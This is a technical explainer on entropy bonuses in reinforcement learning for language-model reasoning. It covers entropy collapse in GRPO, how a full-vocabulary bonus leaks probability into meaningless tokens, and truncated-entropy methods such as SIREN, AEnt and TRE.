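# Restricting the entropy bonus to likely tokens and decision points in language-model reinforcement learning

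## Entropy, exploration and the entropy bonus in language-model training

An entropy bonus is a term in a reinforcement-learning objective that rewards randomness, so that the system keeps trying different actions instead of settling on the first one that earns a reward. The technique dates from the early 1990s and became common in training for games and simulated robots, but it has worked less well for large language models. A model writing out mathematical reasoning picks thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) in a row, each from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000, and at any given point nearly all of the vocabulary would be nonsense. A bonus for randomness across the whole vocabulary rewards that nonsense too. Researchers have therefore tried to restrict the bonus, either to tokens that already have a fair probability or to the few places in a text where the reasoning could go more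 than one way.

### Token entropy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The sampling program draws a token from this next-token distribution and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. In the reinforcement-learning terms that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. Appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy, and if its distributions narrow, nothing in the environment will widen the range of texts again.

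Token entropy measures how spread out one such distribution is. For a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ and probabilities $p_t(v)$ at position $t$,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v),$$

in units called nats. The value is zero when a single token has all the probability. It peaks at $\ln|\mathcal{V}|$, about 11.9 nats for 150,000 tokens, when every token is equally likely.

If the text so far ends in "2 + 2 =" and the policy gives "4" a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01, the entropy at that position is 0.056 nats. The entropy is 1.28 nats at the end of a proof step where the next sentence may open with "So" (0.4), "But" (0.3), "Suppose" (0.2) or "Wait" (0.1). The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of equally likely options, which is 1.06 for the sum and 3.6 for the proof.

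At most positions in real reasoning text, the model is nearly certain of the next token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% exceeded 0.672. The low-entropy tokens included word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas, while the high-entropy tokens included words such as "however", "because", "suppose" and "wait". *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also reports higher entropy for "first", "because" and "however".

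Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens because the choice made there can send the reasoning in a different direction. Entropy depends on the position rather than the word, so "because" may be almost certain in one sentence and one of several options in the next. The threshold of 0.672 is the 80th percentile of that sample. Forking tokens are the upper end of a continuous scale, and many tokens with intermediate entropy partly steer the reasoning and partly continue it.

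### Learning from verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the final answer is correct and scores the response as a whole, without scoring the intermediate steps. Most work on restricted entropy bonuses builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or on a close variant.

GRPO starts by sampling a group of $G$ responses to the same question. The checker scores them, giving rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that response did than its group:

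$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response inherits the advantage of that response, whether or not it had anything to do with the outcome. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Token $t$ of response $i$ contributes the term

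$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\Big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\Big),$$

and training maximises $J_{\mathrm{PO}}$, the expected value of this term after averaging first over the tokens of each response and then over the $G$ responses. Here $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The clip removes any gain from pushing that ratio more than $\varepsilon$, often 0.2, in the direction that the advantage favours. *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which many later recipes leave out.

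The scale of this sampling has grown quickly. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question, each of at most 1,024 tokens, and scored them with a trained reward model. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drew 16 responses of up to 20,480 tokens and scored them with a rule-based reward.

### Entropy collapse

The training loop works against exploration because it can only reinforce responses that the policy has sampled, and the policy mostly samples responses that are already likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the change in its score, which in turn tracks the advantage. This means that reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy and reinforcing a rare one raises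 it, according to *Recipe* (2025), the page on this work in the documentation of the training library verl. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

The result is entropy collapse, in which token entropy drops towards zero early in training and the sampled answers become nearly identical. *DAPO* describes this in its first runs with plain GRPO. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical account of post-training, reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps while the agent stopped exploring.

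Learning stalls because GRPO's gradient depends on differences in reward between responses to the same question. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the gradient. When the policy answers a question correctly half the time, the chance that 16 independent samples all succeed or all fail is about 3 in 100,000. At a success rate of 99% or 1%, the chance is 85%. A policy that has settled on one answer per question, right or wrong, therefore gets little training signal. *DAPO* discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more questions until the batch is full. This restores the gradient but doesn't help with questions that the policy never answers correctly.

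*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) shows that, for a softmax policy, the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy, summed over the response. Low entropy therefore guarantees a small gradient, so learning can stall even when the policy is poor. A second bound limits the remaining shortfall in reward to the gradient size divided by a factor that shrinks as the best responses become less likely. This means that collapse loses little reward if the policy has settled on correct answers, but leaves it stuck if it has settled on wrong ones.

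Researchers disagree about how far entropy determines final accuracy. Cui and colleagues fitted the relation $R = -a\,e^{H} + b$ between mean entropy $H$ and test performance $R$ in runs without entropy control, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Under this relation, training gains accuracy by losing entropy and reaches a ceiling of $b - a$ when entropy reaches zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, and that entropy is not a reliable proxy for performance on most benchmarks. Both findings can be true, since the fitted relation describes uncontrolled runs, but together they are a reason not to treat higher entropy as an achievement in itself.

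### The standard bonus

The oldest remedy is to pay the policy for entropy directly. The objective becomes

$$J = J_{\mathrm{PO}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} H_t,$$

where $|o|$ is the length of the response and $\beta$ is the entropy coefficient. This is the full-vocabulary bonus: each $H_t$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, and every position counts equally. The coefficient sets an exchange rate. At $\beta = 0.001$, one extra nat of mean token entropy adds as much to the objective as a gain of 0.001 in the reward term. Since entropy is greatest when all tokens are equally likely, the bonus pulls every distribution towards uniform, taking probability from the favourites and giving it to the rest.

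Williams and Peng (1991), in *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested an early form of the idea. They used several variants of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, to search for the optima of known functions. The variant that also maximised entropy did especially well on the more hierarchically organised tasks. Shen follows the bonus from there through three algorithms that made it standard: A3C in 2016, PPO (from which GRPO takes its clipping) in 2017 and SAC in 2018. The gains in games and robotics were considerable, and a constant coefficient was often enough. According to Shen, the bonus helps because a policy-gradient method that never samples the best action will over-reinforce the best of those it has sampled, and the bonus keeps untried actions likely enough to be sampled.

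Those tasks were small compared with language generation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* that the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah choose a movement in three to six continuous dimensions for a few hundred to about a thousand steps, while a reasoning model chooses from a whole vocabulary for several thousand. Wang and colleagues add that traditional reinforcement learning typically draws each action from a bell curve of preset width, so the entropy is the same at every step, whereas a language model starts with most positions already close to certain and must keep them that way to produce readable text.

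The results for language models are mixed. Shen found that the standard bonus added very little to GRPO. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the bonus improved test performance, and in its preliminary runs a coefficient of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse more effectively than 0.001. Jiang and colleagues tried the same two values on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that 0.001 was safe but 0.005 caused an entropy explosion, a runaway rise in token entropy that usually ends in incoherent text. The training set-ups differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a coefficient that helps one run and destabilises another is hard to tune. Yang and colleagues conclude in their survey that where to apply the bonus matters as much as how strongly to apply it.

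### Restricting the bonus, restricting the update

Two sets determine where a bonus acts: the positions $M$ at which it applies, and the support $S_t$, the tokens over which it computes the entropy at position $t$. In general form,

$$J = J_{\mathrm{PO}} + \beta\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{t \in M} H_t^{S_t},$$

where $H_t^{S_t}$ is the entropy of the probabilities inside $S_t$ after rescaling them to sum to one. The full-vocabulary bonus takes every position and every token.

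Restriction by token shrinks $S_t$, the set of tokens that count toward the bonus. Shen's method, AEnt, keeps a fixed percentage of the vocabulary at each position, choosing the most probable tokens. SIREN, by Jiang and colleagues, keeps the nucleus, the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. Under both methods, the policy can no longer earn the bonus by spreading probability over improbable tokens. Restriction by position, which SIREN also uses, shrinks $M$, the set of positions where the bonus applies, to those that are likely to be decision points, leaving out word endings and half-finished formulas.

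Both restrictions change the entropy bonus and leave $J_{\mathrm{PO}}$ unchanged. Wang and colleagues, whose paper often comes up in the same discussions, changed $J_{\mathrm{PO}}$ itself. They zeroed the reward-driven term for every token whose entropy was outside the top 20% of the batch, and they trained with no entropy bonus. They found that a minority of tokens drives most of the learning from the reward signal. This makes it plausible that an entropy bonus at those positions would help, but they did not test one.

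Several other remedies for collapse also act on the reward-driven update. *DAPO* raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 (clip-higher), which gives rare tokens a little more room to grow. With the limit at 0.2, the update stops raising a token of probability 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token at 0.9 could nominally rise to 1.08, so the limit does not constrain it. Cui and colleagues limit how much the update changes the tokens with the highest covariance. *Reasoning with Exploration* adds an entropy term to the advantage but blocks the gradient through it, so the term changes how strongly training reinforces a token without directly rewarding entropy. These methods are alternatives to a restricted bonus, and some serve as baselines in tests of it.

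### Measuring accuracy and exploration

Evaluations in this field sample each problem many times, because a single attempt at a short competition paper is a noisy measure. The metric avg@k is the mean accuracy over $k$ samples, maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among the $k$ samples, and pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of the $k$ samples solves.

Suppose 8 of 32 samples give the correct answer to a problem and the other 24 are spread over many wrong answers, each less common than the correct one. The problem scores 25% on avg@32 but counts as solved on both maj@32 and pass@32. The gap between avg@32 and maj@32 can be wide in practice. Jiang and colleagues measured 11.0% on avg@32 and 30.0% on maj@32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, without further training.

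The three metrics are equal for a fully collapsed policy, because all 32 samples give the same answer. A pass@k well above avg@k is therefore a rough sign that the policy still reaches solutions it does not usually produce. The sign is rough because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy whose answers vary widely will sometimes be right by luck.

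## How a bonus over the whole vocabulary turns text into gibberish

A model can easily earn a full-vocabulary entropy bonus by giving probability to meaningless tokens. There are so many of these tokens that spreading a very small share of probability over them raises entropy a great deal.

### Splitting the entropy of one position

Call the plausible tokens at a position the head and the rest of the vocabulary the tail, and let $q$ be the total probability of the tail. Drawing a token amounts to choosing between head and tail and then drawing a token within the chosen group. The chain rule for entropy adds up the uncertainty of these steps:

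$$H = h(q) + (1-q)\,H_{\text{head}} + q\,H_{\text{tail}}, \qquad h(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

$H_{\text{head}}$ and $H_{\text{tail}}$ are the entropies within the head and the tail, after rescaling each group's probabilities to sum to one, and $h(q)$ is the entropy of the choice between them.

Suppose that a position has three plausible tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that every other token has probability zero. The entropy is 0.90 nats. Making the three tokens equally likely would raise it by 0.20 nats to 1.10, but would require moving 27% of the total probability from the most likely token to the other two. The policy could instead move 1% of the total probability evenly onto 150,000 tail tokens, keeping the three plausible tokens in proportion. The split between plausible and tail tokens then adds 0.056 nats. The tail's own entropy of 11.9 nats, weighted by 0.01,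 adds another 0.119, and the plausible tokens' contribution falls by 0.009. The net gain is 0.17 nats, nearly as much as from making the three plausible tokens equally likely.

An even spread gives the largest entropy gain, but the result doesn't depend on it. If the same 1% goes to only 1,000 tail tokens, the gain is still 0.12 nats.

Real distributions are at least as lopsided as the example. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* that, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 entries in Qwen2.5-7B's vocabulary had a probability above one in a million. At many positions only one token is right, as after "2 + 2 =". Spreading probability within the head there makes mistakes more likely, while moving 1% of the probability into the tail still adds 0.175 nats of entropy. Since the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token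 at most positions, the extra entropy there comes mainly from the tail.

The damage becomes noticeable only over a whole response. If 1% of the probability leaks to the tail at every position, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without drawing one from the tail is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. At a leak of 0.1%, the chance is 37%. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, make the same argument in general form, with the probability of a coherent chain of $T$ tokens scaling as $(1-q)^T$ for a leak of $q$ per step. This assumes that the leak is constant and that a single stray token makes the chain incoherent. A policy can sometimes ignore or correct a stray token, so the formula overstates the damage from small leaks, but it explains why a leak too small to notice in one sentence can ruin a long derivation.

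### The pull on each token's score

That a leak would earn the bonus doesn't prove that training produces one. Training changes the scores (logits) that the softmax turns into probabilities, so the relevant quantity is the derivative of the entropy with respect to each score. Write $\pi_a$ for the probability of token $a$ and $z_a$ for its score. Raising $z_a$ raises $\pi_a$ at the rate $\pi_a(1-\pi_a)$ and lowers every other $\pi_b$ at the rate $\pi_a\pi_b$. Inserting these rates into the entropy formula and collecting terms gives

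$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi_a\,(\ln \pi_a + H).$$

Shen's general gradient for entropy-regularised training reduces to the same expression, times the coefficient, when the response is one token long and the reward is zero. The bonus lowers the score of any token whose probability $\pi_a$ is above $e^{-H}$, which is one divided by the effective number of options, and raises the score of any token below that threshold. Every tail token's score is pushed up, but only very slightly, because the factor $\pi_a$ in the expression is tiny.

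The table applies the formula to the three-token example as the tail's share grows.

| Probability in the tail | Entropy (nats) | Pull on the first token (0.6) | Pull on the second (0.3) | Pull on the third (0.1) | Summed pull on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.92 | −0.24 | +0.09 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 1% | 1.06 | −0.32 | +0.04 | +0.12 | +0.15 |
| 5% | 1.65 | −0.62 | −0.11 | +0.07 | +0.66 |

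When 0.1% of the probability has leaked to the tail, the bonus works much as its users intend. It lowers the probability of the most likely token and mostly raises the two plausible alternatives, with about 7% of the upward pull going to the tail. At 1%, the tail receives almost half of the upward pull. At 5%, it receives nine-tenths, and the bonus is already pushing down the second most likely token. The pull on the tail grows almost in proportion to the probability already there, so the leak grows faster as it gets larger.

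The pulls on the tail tokens can add up because a language model computes all its scores at a position from the same internal vector, so one change to its weights can move thousands of them together. At a 1% leak, each tail token receives a pull of only about one millionth, but the summed pull is exactly the rate at which entropy rises when all the tail scores rise by the same amount. If training adjusted every score independently, the sum would be somewhat misleading, although the tail would still gain because the favourite's score falls. With the head's proportions fixed, entropy keeps rising, and the bonus keeps rewarding the shift, until the tail holds more than 99.99% of the probability.

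### When the reward holds a leak back

The reward term opposes the leak, because responses with stray tokens fail more often and training lowers the probability of the tokens in failed responses. A simplified calculation shows when this is enough. Let $\Delta$ be the drop in the chance of a correct answer that a tail token at this position would cause. Raising all the tail scores together increases $q$ at the rate $q(1-q)$, which multiplies both the loss of reward and the gain in entropy. The reward term and the bonus both average over tokens, so the length of the response cancels as well. Leaving aside clipping and GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the leak grows when

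$$\beta\left[\ln\frac{1-q}{q} + H_{\text{tail}} - H_{\text{head}}\right] > \Delta.$$

In the three-token example, the bracket is about 17 for leaks of a few tenths of a percent. With a coefficient of 0.005, the bonus therefore outweighs the reward wherever a stray token lowers the chance of success by less than about 0.09. With a coefficient of 0.001, that threshold drops to about 0.02.

Length matters because $\Delta$ depends on the rest of the response. If another stray token has already ruined the answer, one more does no further harm. Suppose a policy would solve half its problems in 1,000 tokens if it never left the head, and that any tail token is fatal. At a leak of 0.1% per position, one more stray token lowers the reward by 0.18 on average, enough to outweigh the entropy bonus even at the larger coefficient, 0.005. At 0.2%, the loss is only 0.07, and the bonus at that coefficient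 outweighs it. The leak at which the bonus starts to outweigh the loss is just under 0.2% for a coefficient of 0.005 and just over 0.3% for 0.001. For responses of 8,000 tokens, the threshold for the larger coefficient is about 0.02%. These figures are illustrations, not measurements, but they show how a run can look stable for some time and then fail quickly.

On a problem that the policy never solves, $\Delta$ is zero and the reward does not counteract the leak. The same is true of every problem once an explosion has made all responses fail, because all the advantages are then zero and only the bonus still has a gradient. Clipping does not prevent the leak either, because it limits only the reward-driven term.

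The bonus is also larger than its coefficient suggests. A response receives one reward in total, but its entropy can reach 11.9 nats at every position. Because both terms average over tokens, training behaves roughly as if it maximised expected reward plus $\beta$ times the summed entropy of the response. At $\beta = 0.001$, an extra nat at each of 1,000 positions adds as much to the objective as a correct answer. A policy that writes pure noise would therefore score higher than a perfect solver, even though this coefficient works well in practice. The text stays readable during training because the reward counteracts small shifts of probability to unlikely tokens, and the policy never moves far enough towards noise for the entropy bonus to outweigh the reward.

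### What an exploded policy looks like

Jiang and colleagues examined the policy from their failed Qwen2.5-Math-7B run with a coefficient of 0.005. They sampled eight responses of up to 3,072 tokens for each question and used no penalty for drifting from the original model. Entropy rose sharply at step 40 of a planned 714, or after about 640 updates at 16 per step.

They then gave one AIME 2024 question to the original model and to the step-40 checkpoint and compared the distributions for the first token of the answer. In the original model, a few meaningful tokens had almost all the probability. In the step-40 checkpoint, the distribution was nearly uniform, and many meaningless tokens had moved to the top of the ranking. No earlier generated text could have affected the first token, so the flattening must come from the weights.

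In the rest of the response, the original model had low token entropy at most positions, with isolated peaks at words such as "To", "Once" and "Then". After the explosion, nearly every position had high entropy and the text was meaningless. The first 200 tokens of further cases from AIME 2025 showed the same pattern.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty also spreads along the text, because an odd token early on makes the next one harder to predict, which makes further odd tokens more likely. This is plausible and consistent with Shen's full gradient for responses of more than one token. That gradient credits each token with the entropy of the positions that follow, so training would reinforce a token partly for leading into confusing text. The comparison, however, covers a handful of questions and two snapshots, the original model and a checkpoint that had already failed. It shows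 where the policy ended up, but not how much of the rise came from leakage at each position and how much from uncertainty spreading along the text.

With a coefficient of 0.05, Hu and colleagues also saw entropy climb to its upper limit and the policy become uniform. The failure can be more gradual. In a GRPO run with a constant bonus, Shen found that entropy was stable early on but began to swing widely after about 200 steps, while accuracy stopped improving.

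### A bound on the lost reward

Shen gives a theoretical account of why the bonus helps in small tasks and struggles in language generation. Proposition 1, his result for training without a bonus, limits the shortfall in reward in proportion to the gradient size $g$. Proposition 2 covers a softmax policy trained with a full-vocabulary bonus of coefficient $\lambda$. If the gradient of the combined objective is no larger than $g$, the shortfall on any question satisfies

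$$V^{*} - V^{\pi} \;\le\; \frac{g^2}{2\lambda\, C_\lambda} + \lambda H \log\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{|\mathcal{A}^{*}|^{1/H}}.$$

In this formula, $H$ is the horizon (the maximum number of tokens in a response), not the entropy. $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ are the expected rewards of the best policy and the current one, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $|\mathcal{A}^*|$ is the number of optimal responses. The factor $C_\lambda$ depends on how well the policy covers the possible texts.

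The bonus helps through the fraction, which contains $g^2$ where Proposition 1 has $g$. As training settles and the gradient shrinks, $g^2$ shrinks much faster than $g$. But the bonus also adds a bias, the term after the fraction, which equals $\lambda(H\log|\mathcal{A}| - \log|\mathcal{A}^*|)$. Here $H\log|\mathcal{A}|$ is the entropy of a policy that picks every token at random, and $\log|\mathcal{A}^*|$ is the most entropy a policy can have while giving only optimal responses. Their difference, multiplied by the coefficient $\lambda$, is the most extra bonus a policy could gain by abandoning correct answers. The bias grows with the length of the response and the size of the vocabulary, and shrinks when there are many correct ways to answer.

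The bias can be small in a game with a few actions and many good sequences, but it is very large in a language model. Shen's first experiment used a coefficient of 0.002 and responses of up to 3,072 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the random-policy part alone comes to 73, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. The bias would fall below 1 only if about 85% of the vocabulary were acceptable at every position.

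The bound is too loose to predict how much accuracy a run will lose, because it sets an upper limit of 73 on a quantity that never exceeds 1. The fraction is no tighter, since $C_\lambda$ includes the squared probability of the least likely token and a division by the number of texts the policy could write. The proposition helps identify what makes the bonus risky and supports the case for counting entropy over fewer tokens, but it does not show that a full-vocabulary bonus must fail.

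Shen also tested how sparse correct answers affect the bonus, using an artificial task with 100,000 actions in which each episode ends after one action. Between 1 and 15 actions earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2 and the rest earn nothing. Shen tuned each method by grid search and averaged the results over 20 runs. The standard bonus beat plain training when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but did not improve on it when 5 or fewer were.

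This agrees with the bias term, but the task differs from language generation in ways that limit what it can establish. Each episode has only one action, so errors cannot accumulate. The starting policy is also much closer to uniform than a trained language model's. Shen drew the initial scores of the optimal actions and 500 others from a bell curve centred on 1, and all remaining scores from one centred on 0. The second group is so large that the first starts with only about 1.4% of the probability. The policy therefore begins in something like the exploded state and has to find a few good actions among a great many. The test is better evidence of how the bonus slows that search than of how a confident policy starts to leak probability.

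### Longer responses

Huang and colleagues varied the maximum number of tokens the model could write while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, with and without a full-vocabulary bonus. The tasks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. The bonus coefficients were 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01.

At the shortest limits, 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown, the two smaller coefficients improved accuracy, but this advantage disappeared as the limit rose. On MATH, all three coefficients did worse than plain PPO from 4,096 tokens upwards. On Countdown, even the smallest no longer helped at 512 tokens. The largest coefficient lowered Countdown accuracy at every limit, by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 points at 512, from plain PPO's 64.12% to almost zero.

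The collapse at 0.01 fits the leakage account well, but the results for smaller coefficients are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues conclude that valid reasoning becomes statistically impossible over long responses, yet at 0.001 the bonus lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on MATH, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and 0.9 points on Countdown, with a limit of 512. The survival formula predicts a far larger effect, the loss of all coherent text, for even a modest leak.

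One reason for caution is that the experiment sampled from the full distribution during training but only from the nucleus at $p = 0.7$ during testing. If a policy leaked a few percent of its probability into the tail, it would never draw a tail token during testing, so stray tokens cannot directly explain its lower test scores. Any harm from them must have come through training, for example because ruined responses gave a poorer learning signal. The experiment also varied the length limit rather than the length itself, and it did not measure how much probability the tail held. It shows that the full-vocabulary bonus becomes less useful when the model has room to write more, which is what leakage would cause, but there could be other explanations.

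### Counting the tail without weighting it

Hu and colleagues' first theorem gives a minimum size for the tail, the set of tokens with probability below $\delta$. Probabilities sum to one, so at most $1/\delta$ tokens can have a probability of $\delta$ or more. In a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, at least $V - 1/\delta$ must therefore be in the tail. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $V = 152{,}064$, the tail contains at least 151,064 tokens.

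The second theorem starts from the derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability, which has size $|1 + \ln \pi_a|$ and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Hu and colleagues add up this factor over the tail $A_\delta$ and call the sum the total tail instability:

$$\text{TTI} = \sum_{a \in A_\delta} |1 + \ln \pi_a| \;\ge\; \left(V - \frac{1}{\delta}\right)|1 + \ln\delta|.$$

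The inequality is correct for thresholds below $1/e$, about 0.37, and the sum grows with the vocabulary. But the sum gives every tail token full weight, however improbable. Training acts on scores, and the derivative with respect to a score includes an extra factor $\pi_a$, which makes the derivative close to zero for a very unlikely token despite the large logarithm.

In the three-token example, when the leak grows from 0.1% to 1%, the summed pull on the tail's scores rises almost ninefold, from 0.018 to 0.155. But the total tail instability falls from about 2.7 million to 2.3 million, because the logarithms of more probable tokens are smaller in magnitude. The instability measure is therefore highest when the tail holds almost no probability and the pull on it is weakest.

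Hu and colleagues concede most of this. They describe the sum as a diagnostic in probability space, acknowledge that the factor they omit is generally small for tail tokens, and do not claim that training must diverge. They also argue that the pressure on the tail accumulates with response length. This argument is stronger, because entropy accrues at every position while the reward comes once. Still, the theorems establish only that the tail is large, and the danger depends on how much probability it already holds.

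In the same paper, Hu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the bonus computed over different sets of tokens. On AIME 2024, the model scored 53.2% with the full-vocabulary bonus, 57.9% with no bonus, and 58.1% with a bonus computed only over head tokens. The benchmark has 30 problems, so the 4.7-point loss amounts to between one and two problems, and they did not repeat the training runs. Still, this is the cleanest available test of whether the tail causes the harm, because the two bonuses differed only in whether they included it.

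## Computing entropy over the likely tokens only

SIREN, AEnt and TRE (Huang and colleagues' method) all compute the bonus from truncated entropy, the entropy over a set of likely tokens only. But they choose the set by different rules, and the resulting bonuses behave very differently.

### The calculation

Let $S$ be the support at one position and $M$ the total probability that the policy gives to it. ($M$ is a number here, not the set of positions in the general formula above.) The calculation has four steps:

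1. Rank the tokens by the policy's scores and choose $S$ by a fixed rule, such as the 20 highest.
2. Rescale the probabilities inside $S$ to sum to one, so that $p_a = \pi_a / M$.
3. Compute the truncated entropy, $\tilde H_S = -\sum_{a \in S} p_a \ln p_a$.
4. Add the bonus to the objective and backpropagate, treating $S$ as a constant.

Dividing by $M$ gives the same result as applying the softmax to the scores in $S$ alone, so a program can set all other scores to minus infinity and run the softmax again. Step 4 treats $S$ as a constant because membership in $S$ is all or nothing and has no useful derivative. The gradient is exact except where a token enters or leaves $S$.

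The code repository for Ant Group's *AEnt* implements this with little code. Its entropy function finds the lowest-scoring tokens with gradient tracking switched off, masks their scores and applies the softmax. It then computes the entropy as the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the average score. The function averages the original scores, not the masked ones, because zero times minus infinity is undefined in computer arithmetic.

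### Gradients with and without rescaling

Inside the support, the rescaled probabilities behave like an ordinary softmax over a smaller vocabulary. The derivative therefore has the same form as for the full-vocabulary bonus:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde H_S}{\partial z_a} = \begin{cases} -p_a\,(\ln p_a + \tilde H_S) & \text{if } a \in S,\\ 0 & \text{if } a \notin S.\end{cases}$$

The derivative is zero outside the support because tail scores do not appear in the formula for $\tilde H_S$ at all.

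It would be simpler to skip step 2 and add up the original terms, $H_S = -\sum_{a \in S} \pi_a \ln \pi_a$. But each $\pi_a$ depends on every score in the vocabulary, including those in the tail. Raising the score of a tail token $b$ lowers each $\pi_a$ in the support at the rate $\pi_a\pi_b$. The derivative of $-\pi_a \ln \pi_a$ with respect to $\pi_a$ is $-(\ln \pi_a + 1)$. Multiplying the two and summing over the support gives

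$$\frac{\partial H_S}{\partial z_b} = \pi_b \sum_{a \in S} \pi_a(\ln \pi_a + 1) = \pi_b\,(M - H_S).$$

The bonus thus still raises the tail's probability wherever $H_S$ is below $M$. If the support holds nearly all the probability, this happens wherever the entropy is below about one nat. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 80% of tokens had an entropy below 0.672, so most positions meet this condition.

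The cause is the shape of the function $-x\ln x$, which peaks at $x = 1/e$, about 0.37. A token with a probability above 0.37 contributes more to the sum when it loses probability, even if all of that probability goes to meaningless tokens.

The table compares the three bonuses on the earlier example, where the probabilities of three plausible tokens are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1 and the tail has 5% of the total probability.

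| Bonus | Pull on the first token | Pull on the second | Pull on the third | Summed pull on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | −0.62 | −0.11 | +0.07 | +0.66 |
| Three tokens, not rescaled | −0.22 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.002 |
| Three tokens, rescaled | −0.23 | +0.09 | +0.14 | 0 |

Skipping the rescaling does little harm here, because the head's entropy sum is close to $M$. Rescaling matters more at confident positions. If the support is a single token with probability 0.99, the bonus without rescaling can grow only if that token loses probability to the tail. If nothing opposed it, the bonus would lower the token's probability to 0.37 and leave 63% of the probability outside the support. With rescaling, the entropy of a single token is always zero, so the bonus has no effect.

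With rescaling, the tail can still gain probability in two ways. The first is through the weights that all the scores share. An update that raises the scores of "But" and "Suppose" at one position also shifts thousands of other scores, some upwards. The bonus no longer rewards these increases, but it doesn't penalise them.

The tail also gains probability when the most likely token's score falls, because the softmax divides the lost probability among all the other tokens. If training could adjust each score independently and nothing opposed the bonus, the three plausible tokens would become equally likely, and a tail of 1% would grow to 1.27%. The bonus's changes to the plausible tokens' scores sum to zero, so their average score stays constant. The tail's odds therefore grow by a factor of the arithmetic mean of the plausible tokens' starting probabilities divided by their geometric mean,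 and then stop growing, whereas the full-vocabulary bonus would keep increasing them.

### How SIREN, TRE and AEnt choose the support

SIREN recomputes the nucleus at every position. Jiang and colleagues reason that meaningful tokens consistently rank at the top of the original model's distribution, so a cutoff on cumulative probability should separate them from the rest. They do not state their value of $p$, so the comparisons below assume 0.95, a common choice when sampling text.

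Huang and colleagues call their support a trust region. They borrow the term from an older algorithm that limits how far each update may move the policy, but in TRE it means only a set of tokens. The TRE-K variant takes the $K$ tokens with the highest scores, with $K = 2$ in the main experiments. TRE-P takes the nucleus, with a threshold of 0.99. Both variants then multiply the truncated entropy by a scaling factor:

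$$\text{bonus}_t = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{V}|}{\ln|S_t|}\,\tilde H_{S_t}, \qquad \text{or } 0 \text{ if } |S_t| = 1.$$

The factor raises the maximum bonus at every position to the maximum of the full-vocabulary bonus, about 11.9 nats. For a vocabulary of 150,000, the factor is 17.2 when the support has two tokens, 10.8 when it has three and 4.0 when it has twenty. An even split between two words therefore earns as much as an even split over the whole vocabulary would earn under the standard bonus. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the minus sign that appears in the loss equation. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would penalise entropy.)

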